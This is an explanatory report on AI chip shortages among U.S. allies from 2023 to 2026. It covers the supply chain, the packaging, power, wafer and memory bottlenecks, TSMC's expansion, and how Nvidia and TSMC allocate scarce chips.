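# AI Chip Scarcity Among U.S. Allies, 2023–2026

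## What are AI chips, who makes them, and what does it mean for an ally to be short of them?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and most other modern AI. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models, often with tens of thousands of chips in one data centre. From 2023 to 2026, demand for AI chips mostly exceeded supply. A few American technology companies bought most of them, and U.S. allies had to buy in the same market. Some other friendly countries also needed a licence from the U.S. government.

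The industry calls the processing power of these chips "compute". Companies with more compute can produce better AI models, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Compute also limits how many people can use a model. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened its usage limits at peak hours because demand had grown so fast.

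### What the chip does

A neural network is in practice a very large collection of numbers called weights. To process a sentence, a computer turns the words into lists of numbers, multiplies those by the weights, adds up the products and passes the totals to the next layer of the network, which repeats the process. Each step is simple, but a large model performs billions or more of them for each word it writes. An ordinary computer's central processor has a few fast cores suited to varied tasks, whereas an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training a model means running these calculations over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights along the way. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights, but it happens every time somebody asks a question.

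An AI chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can do calculations with them, so slow memory limits even a fast processor. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. CNAS explains that, for models in daily use, performance depends heavily on how quickly the chip can move data through that memory.

AI accelerators are sometimes called "transformer chips" after the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that most current AI models use. The design suits accelerators because it relates the words in a passage to one another through large multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Data centres also need many electrical transformers, which change the voltage of a power supply and are unrelated to the neural network design.

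Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the best-known AI chips. They descend from graphics processors for video games and are still called GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI hardware, also counts GPUs from the American company AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei. To add up these different chips, Epoch converts them into "H100 equivalents", named after a 2023 Nvidia chip. The conversion uses each chip's top speed at one kind of low-precision arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a given job.

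### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies carry out every stage of manufacture, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). In the Fortune article *Nvidia and AMD’s ‘special treatment’ from Trump*, Gordon (2025) traces the countries involved, many of which are American allies.

A chip's design is a set of extremely fine patterns, which lithography machines use light to print onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The smallest features need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies machines that use it. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other tools that chip factories need, such as those that coat and etch the wafer, and Japanese companies are also important suppliers of blank wafers and specialist chemicals.

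In Taiwan, TSMC uses these machines to make roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its factories build up the circuits in layers, in rooms that CNAS notes are cleaner than a hospital operating theatre, because one speck of dust can destroy a chip. The finished wafer yields the logic dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. Nvidia also uses Samsung of South Korea to make wafers, but Gordon describes TSMC as the only manufacturer able to make the newest generation of advanced chips.

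SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins these stacks to the logic dies on a common base so that they work as one chip. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the final products. Nvidia names three of them: Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand.

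The chips are finally installed in a data centre, which needs enough electricity and cooling to run them. All the AI chips sold by early 2026 amounted to more than 15 million H100 equivalents and together needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

TSMC's first factory in Arizona already makes fairly advanced chips, and Nvidia is adding suppliers in the United States and Latin America, but Nvidia still describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia. U.S. allies and partners do most of the work between designing a chip and installing it in a data centre, and no country, including the United States, can currently make a leading AI chip alone.

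### Who ends up with the chips

Those countries buy much less than they help to make. The table gives a first, rough measure of this by showing each region's share of Nvidia's revenue. The first two columns come from the company's annual report, and the third from its filing for the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

| Customer's headquarters | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
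| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | 69% | 62% |
| Taiwan | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| Everywhere else | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The bottom row covers Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, the Gulf and all of Europe. It understates what allies receive, because Nvidia assigns each sale to the home country of the company that pays it directly. If a German carmaker buys its servers from an American vendor, the chips inside count as an American sale. Many of Nvidia's Taiwanese customers are manufacturers building servers for other companies. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. It did not split that figure between the two, and the accounts don't show how much allies receive in total.

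Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies that run data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That leaves about 24% for everyone else, including other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, and every business, university and government in allied and partner countries. The allied share must therefore be smaller than 24%, probably much smaller. Epoch acknowledges that its data do not capture every owner, but an error large enough to change this conclusion seems unlikely.

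AI chips can be rented as well as owned. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, and a hospital in Madrid can rent from similar companies. The chips it uses may be nearby even if an American firm owns them, since CNAS notes that most American chip exports involve American firms building data centres abroad. A country can therefore host many chips while owning very few of them.

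### Allies and partners

The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) defines a security ally as a country covered by a written agreement that clearly obliges the United States to defend it. A treaty ally is a security ally whose agreement is a treaty. A partner works closely with the United States but has no such promise. Politicians use "ally" more loosely, for almost any friendly government.

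The largest group of treaty allies is NATO, which has 31 members besides the United States, including Canada, Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands. The Lieber Institute at West Point lists American defence treaties in the Pacific with Australia and New Zealand, the Philippines, Japan and South Korea. All date from the early 1950s, though Japan's was replaced in 1960. Thailand is a less obvious ally. Its alliance rests on the Manila Pact of 1954 and a joint statement of 1962. Both governments reaffirmed these in the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand-United States Communiqué on Strategic Alliance and Partnership*. The Stimson Center also counts the Rio Treaty, which covers much of Latin America, but that region plays a small part in the chip trade.

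Taiwan, Singapore, India and the Gulf states are partners. Singapore has a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, Malaysia and New Zealand, but the United States is not a party to it.

The term "major non-NATO ally" in American law can cause confusion, because the status includes no promise of defence. The president can grant it to a country, and eCFR's *Organizations and arrangements*, the relevant page of the U.S. government's online regulations, lists 19 holders, including Japan and Pakistan, and adds that Taiwan is to be treated as though it were another. Saudi Arabia obtained the status in November 2025 after years of seeking a defence treaty, according to CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership*. It did not get the treaty, so it remains a partner despite the title.

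Whether America's allies are short of chips depends on who counts as an ally. Counting a large Gulf purchase as an allied one makes the allies look better supplied than Germany or Japan would recognise. The supply chain's least replaceable factories are in Taiwan, which the United States has no treaty obligation to defend. Treaty status is also a poor guide to who needs an export licence. Since October 2023 Washington has required licences for advanced chips bound for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but exempted Israel, although none of the three has a US defence treaty.

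### Three ways to be short

A country can lack chips for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one does little for another.

In a production shortage, customers order more chips than the factories can make. A rich buyer may still be able to pay to be served first, but then another buyer goes without. Google, for example, reportedly could not make as many of its own AI chips as it had planned for 2026 because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity. A production shortage affects every country at once, including the United States, so the signs to look for are factories running at full capacity and suppliers turning away customers who are ready to pay. Rising prices for old chips are another sign, since computing power normally gets cheaper over time. CNAS cites market data in which the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. However, a lack of powered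 data centres would also raise rental prices, because they cover the building and electricity as well as the chip.

A hosting limit means that chips are for sale but the buyer has nowhere to run them or cannot pay for the whole project. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, though other companies had begun to worry more about chips. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia warned that customers might postpone purchases because they lacked data centres or capital, and it described AI cloud companies that had plenty of demand but could not get cheap long-term loans. Nvidia had begun to guarantee some customers' leases. The signs of a hosting limit are local, such as a long wait for a grid connection, chips in storage, or a customer who asks for later delivery. One test is whether a shipment that arrived tomorrow would be running within a few weeks.

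Under a legal limit, the buyer needs a government's permission and does not have it yet. A company in the United Arab Emirates with cash, land and ample electricity still has to wait for an American licence before it can import Nvidia's best chips. Signs of a legal limit include pending applications and orders that are ready but have not shipped. The best evidence comes from rule changes. If deliveries jump soon after a licence arrives, the law was probably holding them back. Deliveries may not jump, however, if the buyer's own government also imposes a limit. In 2026 Washington licensed small sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to certain Chinese customers, but Beijing restricted the purchases and Nvidia shipped only a fraction of what it was allowed to.

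Shortages often have more than one cause, and the main obstacle changes over time. In 2024 and 2025 it was most often power, but by February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying that it "goes back and forth" and that chips were the problem again. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. A power shortage in one year can therefore contribute to a production shortage a few years later.

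The same mechanism makes national figures hard to interpret. A country may own few AI chips because TSMC could not make enough, because its grid could not power a data centre, or because its buyers never received an export licence. Its companies may also have been content to rent chips from an American cloud provider, or may not have wanted much compute, in which case there is no scarcity to explain. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what buyers in that country tried to order, and who or what stopped them.

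## Why could chip production not keep up with demand?

AI chip production, measured in computing power, was growing more than threefold a year by early 2026, according to CNAS, but buyers still wanted more than they could get. A working AI chip needs a logic die, memory, packaging and a powered data centre, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be put to use. The scarcest was packaging in 2023, electricity for data centres in 2024 and 2025, and both logic wafers and memory in 2026.

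### Packaging, 2023

TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process mounts dies and memory stacks on a thin slice of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Few products needed CoWoS before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so TSMC had little capacity for it when orders for AI chips jumped. This shortage could prevent a chip designer from shipping products even when the dies and memory were finished.

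TSMC eased the packaging shortage by adding lines, and other companies took some of the work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists ASE and Amkor among the outside contractors. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 chips bound for China. Intel sells EMIB, a rival to TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, and Google and Amazon have started to adopt it for their own AI chips. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as "tight but easing".

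Four months later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about competition from Intel, and a shortage is a convenient reason to welcome a competitor. But CNAS also reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million, apparently for lack of CoWoS packaging capacity.

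The two accounts can be reconciled. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to have, because packaging lines without wafers would stand idle. That leaves little spare packaging capacity, so a factory that produces more wafers than planned can bring the packaging problem back. The packages are also getting bigger. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, which includes a partial transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Each of these larger packages will take up more room on a packaging line.

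### Power, 2024 and 2025

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, roughly as much as a small electric heater. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run at most a million chips, and fewer once cooling and networking are included. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York State. The chips themselves needed only about 10 gigawatts, and the total was presumably higher because it included everything else in the buildings.

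Power companies rarely have that much to spare near a planned site, and a new connection can require a substation or a transmission line. Power became less of a constraint partly because developers built their own generators, which the article *Silicon ceiling* describes as an increasingly common choice, and partly because chips became scarcer than power. In the same article, Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis points out that there are not enough chips to fill the data centres now under construction. By January 2026, TSMC's customers had told Wei much the same, asking TSMC to solve the silicon shortage first and not worry about anything else, according to the statements that CNAS collected.

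So chips overtook power as the main constraint, although power remained a problem. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its planned Stargate data centre in Britain, citing energy costs (Goldman 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). According to CNAS, when American executives call chips the tightest constraint, they are already counting on data centres abroad. Restricting exports to allied countries could therefore make powered data centres the bottleneck again.

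### Logic wafers, 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, such as 3 nanometres, although the number no longer corresponds to any part of the chip. A lower number means finer circuits. TSMC began commercial shipments from its 3-nanometre lines in 2023. For the first few years, most of the output went into phones and laptops, and Apple was a leading customer. Nvidia's AI chips stayed on an older generation.

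The AI companies then moved to 3-nanometre production lines at about the same time. Google's newest chips were in production there in 2025, Nvidia and Amazon followed in 2026, and AMD had already moved. The same lines also make central processors and networking chips for AI server racks, as well as the bottom layers of some high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI took just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026, and their model projects 86% for 2027.

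Those percentages help explain the timing of the shortage. For several years, AI companies could expand without new factories by outbidding phone makers for existing production slots. But going from 60% to 86% of a fixed number of wafers raises AI output by only a little over 40%, and the industry was used to tripling its computing power every year. Better chip designs and new factories add to that, but the easy gains from taking over existing production are mostly gone.

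Weak phone sales could free some wafers for AI chips. Phone makers were due to receive about 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of them to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. Those chips would still need memory and packaging.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The CNAS paper of May 2026 makes the fullest public case that manufacturing had become the main limit. Part of its evidence is that TSMC went from using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 to close to 100% late that year. At times it exceeded 100% by delaying maintenance and running machines beyond their planned capacity. TSMC reportedly refused requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google. In November 2025 Wei put demand for advanced chips at about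 three times what TSMC could make. Customers have since booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all the capacity of a fourth Arizona factory before construction had started.

CNAS also found that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, which fits the other price data. Silicon Data, a firm that tracks the rental market, recorded a rise for Nvidia's newer B200 from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5.04 in mid-March. *Silicon ceiling* reports that H100 rental prices rose around 30% since November, as customers who could not get newer chips settled for older ones. When SemiAnalysis asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster, Chiam and colleagues found that other customers had already taken everything.

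Some of this evidence deserves caution. The accounts of refusals come from press reports, and many of the capacity estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts to investors and chip companies. Executives have a commercial interest in telling shareholders that demand exceeds supply. Rental prices can rise because of a shortage of either chips or buildings with power, so prices alone are not enough to tell which was scarce.

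The factory data are harder to attribute to stockpiling. Running machines past their planned limits is expensive and risks breakdowns, and TSMC would be unlikely to do it for customers who planned to leave the chips in a warehouse. A complaint from inside Nvidia also suggests that the shortage was real. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group there, told Goldman that when he asked for more chips, Nvidia's chief executive sometimes replied, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Nvidia had good reason to supply its own researchers, but it gave priority to paying customers.

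TSMC is producing some extra wafers without new buildings by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and moving some production steps to other factories. Until 2026, it normally stopped adding capacity to a generation once that generation reached its target size, as Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but it is now building new factories for a process that first shipped in 2023.

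### Memory, 2026

Phones, laptops and servers all use working memory called DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies, and the same three companies make both HBM and ordinary DRAM. They can move wafers from one to the other, but HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, partly because the connections that run up through the stack take space on every die, and partly because one faulty die can ruin the stack.

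Suppose a manufacturer has 100 wafers, and each yields one unit of ordinary memory. It then moves 10 of them to HBM.

| | All 100 wafers for ordinary memory | 10 wafers moved to HBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary memory | 100 units | 90 units |
| HBM | 0 units | 2.5 to 3.3 units |
| Total | 100 units | 92.5 to 93.3 units |

AI companies gain about 3 units of memory and everyone else loses 10. The world's memory supply falls by about 7%, even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

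The actual shift of wafers to HBM is larger than the one in the example. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in gigabytes. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of other DRAM, meeting that demand would take more than a fifth of the industry's DRAM wafers.

Computer and phone makers cannot easily leave memory out of a product, so a modest shortfall can raise prices sharply. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and the price of the flash memory used for storage rose by more than 300%. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Dell, Lenovo, Apple and Microsoft have blamed higher product prices on the DRAM shortage. Even Meta, one of the biggest buyers of AI hardware, said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it could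 not get new servers fast enough.

In 2026, high memory prices weakened manufacturers' incentive to make more HBM, which they would normally strengthen. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its profit margins caught up with those on HBM, which manufacturers had sold under contracts at prices agreed earlier. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI chip designers will probably have to offer more in their 2027 contracts if they want extra wafers. Shifting those wafers to HBM would make ordinary memory even scarcer.

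Meanwhile, each AI chip needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell chip, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will carry roughly four times as much as Rubin. The central processor paired with Rubin has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512 for the previous model. Nvidia has also asked for faster HBM, which manufacturers have found difficult to make without a high rate of defects.

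A slump in phone and laptop sales would only partly relieve the HBM shortage. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, that would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, which Chiam and colleagues put at nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But that figure counts gigabytes of ordinary memory. Each gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three of ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would meet only about a quarter of HBM demand. SemiAnalysis also forecast a smaller fall in sales, of 10% to 15%, which manufacturers had probably already planned for.

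In October 2026, Wei told investors that rising component prices were still hurting the market for consumer devices, as 张 reports. Analysts had expected the PC market to shrink by 11% that year and the smartphone market by 13%, according to CNAS. Memory makers have often committed their capacity under longer-term contracts, so a company that wants more may find none at any price. These contracts secure memory for the buyers who sign them but do not add any wafers, which leaves less for companies that buy as they go.

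### Why the factories came too late

A chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, Wei told investors in April 2026. CNAS puts construction alone at two to four years, and sometimes longer. The clean room is often the slowest part, because a manufacturer cannot install machines until this dust-free space is finished. The machines are also scarce. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

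The chips available in 2026 therefore depended on decisions made around 2022 to 2024. A company that started building a factory in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, might have started production in 2025 or 2026 and reached full output between 2026 and 2028. But TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on factories and equipment in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. TSMC's spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

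Chipmakers had recent reasons to be cautious about expanding. Early in the pandemic, car makers and electronics companies expected a recession and cancelled chip orders. When sales recovered, chipmakers had already given that capacity to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021, as nearly finished cars sat on factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. Buyers began ordering more than they needed. A company that wanted 100 chips and expected to receive half its order would ask for 200, or place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one. Chipmakers added capacity to meet these inflated orders. When the shortage ended, the extra orders disappeared, leaving chipmakers with idle capacity and heavy losses.

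The memory makers suffered most. Their industry has gone through this cycle for decades and has shrunk from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three, mostly through bankruptcies. They were losing money in 2023 and 2024, when they would have had to start building factories to be ready for 2026. They also used to get more memory from each wafer almost every year, but that progress has stalled over the past decade, so more output now requires more factories. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

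TSMC faces a similar problem because honest forecasts can still add up to more than total demand. Wei said in July that every customer gives an honest forecast, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three cloud companies each plan to win 40% of a market, they will together order chips for 120% of it. TSMC therefore lowers its customers' forecasts and checks the progress of their data centres to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

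This caution costs the chipmaker less than it costs everyone else. If TSMC builds too much, it is left with empty factories worth tens of billions of dollars, but if it builds too little, it still sells everything it makes and its customers bear most of the loss. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* similarly argues that TSMC has been the constraint on the AI buildout and has already cost the largest technology companies a lot of revenue. That seems right for 2023 and 2024, though it is easier to say in hindsight. Few of the companies now asking for wafers had offered to pay for the factories in advance.

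A market with more producers might have corrected the mistake, but customers for the most advanced logic chips had almost no alternative suppliers. Samsung missed the same expansion and Intel postponed most of its own, according to Rißka in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*. Samsung has since won some chip programmes from Tesla and a place in Nvidia's supply chain, but customers can't simply move a design from one company's process to another's. They have to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which Wei says takes about five years in total.

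Prices did not rise enough to balance supply and demand either. TSMC's prices were already high enough to leave it 67.7% of its revenue after production costs in the second quarter of 2026, but Wei said the company would not raise them four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive it. With prices below what some buyers would pay, TSMC has to decide whose orders to fill.

### TSMC's expansion in Arizona and elsewhere

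In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years together. About 70% to 80% of the budget goes to advanced manufacturing processes, and another 10% to 20% covers packaging, testing and related work. In October, Wei counted nearly 20 factories under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan.

The new 3-nanometre factories matter most for the current shortage. The dates below come from 张's account of the October call.

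| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of volume production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (TSMC's second factory there) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (an additional factory) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (TSMC's second factory there) | 2028 |

None of these will increase wafer supply before 2027, and each will take a year or two after its start date to reach full output. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, which may help indirectly as phone makers move their newest designs to that process.

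The largest promised investments are in Arizona. TSMC had planned six factories there for $165 billion, and the first is already making 4-nanometre chips. In July the company announced another $100 billion, which Wei said would probably fund four or more additional factories, including some for packaging. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market and customer demand. The $265 billion total is therefore closer to a statement of intent than a schedule. Production outside Taiwan also costs more, and 张 reports that TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years.

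By October TSMC was also assessing sites in Texas and was talking to Elon Musk's Terafab project about using capacity in the chip factories Musk plans to build. Any such arrangement would have to leave TSMC running the plant.

A new chip factory can help supply allied countries wherever it is built. Wafers from Arizona and Tainan add to the same world supply, and chips from either can end up in a data centre in Osaka or Frankfurt. But TSMC says it is building in Arizona to meet demand from its leading American customers, so buyers elsewhere may benefit mainly from less competition for wafers from Taiwan.

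### Will the shortage last, or turn into a glut?

Forecasts of when the shortage would end have moved later over the year. CNAS cites Wei as saying on the April call that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In the transcript, however, Wei gave no date for this. When an analyst asked whether supply would still fall short in 2027, he said "we expect this to continue to be very tight." In October, TSMC predicted that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24.

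Investors were more doubtful. Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron fell sharply on the day of that call, amid worries about rising interest rates, AI companies' ability to keep financing their data centres, and calls to slow AI development. TSMC responded by raising its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In late November, people in Taiwan were still nervous enough that the premier called in representatives of finance and industry. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, told them that growth in the chip industry had not changed, and DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short.

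A glut could follow the shortage, because chipmakers are responding to the prices of 2025 and 2026 with factories that will open in 2027 and 2028. Earlier gluts began the same way. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect, on average, that TSMC's capital spending will be $75 billion in 2027, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion. Some orders may also be unreliable. Buyers have the same reason to over-order as they had in 2021, and part of the demand now depends on suppliers that invest in their own customers or guarantee their debts. If credit became scarce, several large buyers could cut their orders in the same quarter. Wei does not rule out a setback before 2030: "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure."

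TSMC says it has allowed for these risks. It sent staff to inspect American data centres and their power supplies, and it checked customers' finances as well as their orders. After adjusting its demand estimates for these risks, it still found more demand than it could supply. Its total capacity has historically grown by only about 4% to 9% a year, so demand would have to fall sharply to leave its most advanced lines empty. Phone and laptop makers could also take back some of the wafers they have lost.

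TSMC's forecast deserves some weight, although a seller's forecast is weak evidence on its own. The company has more to lose than most from being wrong, and if anything it was too cautious in the years that led to the shortage. In October it raised its sales forecast but left its spending plan for the year unchanged, which suggests it was not swept up in a boom. On balance, a glut of advanced logic chips in 2027 looks unlikely. After that, the outlook depends on whether AI companies earn enough to keep paying for new data centres, which cannot be determined by inspecting building sites.

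A glut is more likely to start in memory, because moving production from HBM back to ordinary memory increases total output. If AI companies cut their orders and manufacturers moved 10 wafers back, the market would lose about 3 units of HBM and gain 10 units of ordinary DRAM. Prices could then fall as abruptly as they rose. Cheaper memory would help anyone equipping a data centre in Europe or Japan, but South Korea, home to two of the three manufacturers, would take much of the loss.

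## Who gets chips when there are not enough, and do sales to China push allies back?

TSMC divides its scarce wafers and packaging among chip designers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple. Nvidia then divides its chips among cloud companies, server makers and a few governments. A university or hospital in an allied country depends on both decisions, because it normally buys from a server maker or rents from a cloud company. Since January 2026, an extra rule has required companies to certify, before selling Nvidia's H200 in China, that users in the United States will not lose out, but the rule does not protect users in allied countries.

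### Why sellers ration chips

Nvidia says that when orders exceed supply, it does not raise prices until enough customers withdraw, as a company in a simple market would. "We allocate fairly," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024, as Robison (2024) reported for Fortune. Huang gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. According to the chip industry site SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at each customer's forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether the data centre is ready, and then fills orders in the sequence in which they arrived, regardless of whether a customer offers to pay more.

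Huang's reason was that customers need dependable prices and long-term relationships, according to Web Directions' *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the interview. This makes commercial sense because a cloud company plans a data centre years ahead and borrows against the expected cost. If Nvidia doubled its prices just as the building was finished, the customer might pay once but would probably plan its next building around another company's chips.

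Long contracts also leave less supply to auction than the size of the market suggests. TSMC's customers usually start talks about advanced capacity two to three years before production, and some pay in advance to secure it, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Memory makers negotiate prices and volumes 6 to 12 months ahead. For 2026, Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers, more than half of TSMC's expected output. It is now spending billions of dollars to reserve packaging, testing and component capacity through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). By November 2026, its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*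 (Shilov, 2026).

TSMC gives some preference to customers it expects to keep. CNAS reports that it reserves capacity for companies with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. This gives TSMC some protection if AI orders collapse, because Apple would still need phone chips. Nvidia also has a long record with TSMC, dating to 1998, according to Nvidia's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). Huang told Patel that the two companies had never had a legal contract, according to notes on the interview by bsbarkur (2026). Some commitments must still be on paper, since Nvidia's October 2025 accounts listed $50.3 billion of them for manufacturing, supply and capacity.

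Nvidia also has a reason to spread its chips among many buyers. Its largest customers include Google and Amazon, which make competing chips. If the richest few buyers took everything, Nvidia would depend on companies that are trying to replace it. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes Huang as closely watching how the chips are shared among cloud companies. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of that report, adds that Huang needs to preserve cloud companies loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's TPUs.

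The chips are still expensive. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so it kept about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that even major cloud providers had found the hardware unaffordable and begun to look elsewhere, while a large supply of new wafers and memory was on its way to Nvidia. The report does not establish that Nvidia invented the shortage, although some commentators took it as a sign of that. A company can keep its prices up as supply grows without holding chips back, and TSMC's factories were under real strain.

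Price still affects who gets chips in other ways. Some of TSMC's customers have reportedly offered to pay double the usual rate for wafers. High list prices also keep poorer buyers, such as many universities, from ordering at all.

### Why a hyperscaler comes before an allied government or university

A first-come, first-served queue favours customers who can order early and in bulk. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips a quarter. A hyperscaler orders 400,000 in January, and an allied government orders 5,000 in June, once its parliament has approved the money. If Nvidia fills orders strictly by date, the hyperscaler receives the whole year's output and the government waits until the following January. In an auction, the government could pay extra for its 5,000 chips and perhaps get them by autumn. If Nvidia divided each quarter's output in proportion to unfilled orders, the government would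 have nearly all its chips by December.

Data-centre readiness gives hyperscalers a second advantage. A company with dozens of sites can send a delivery to another building if one is late, whereas a government or university with a single site has to wait. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, reportedly face further checks. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now wants to see a neocloud's customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. This may be difficult for a start-up that needs chips to attract its first customers. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule.

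But Nvidia also wants to keep many buyers, which could help some allied companies. It has disclosed that it may buy up to $32 billion of capacity from neoclouds, which makes it easier for them to borrow. The commitments take effect only if a neocloud secures financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. Governments can negotiate too, as South Korea did when it obtained a promise of chips from Nvidia.

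Huang has publicly stated the queueing rule, and Nvidia's accounts show its commitments to suppliers. The reports about customer lists and TSMC's treatment of Apple come from journalists and analysts. Nvidia declined to comment on the customer lists and has not published its requirements.

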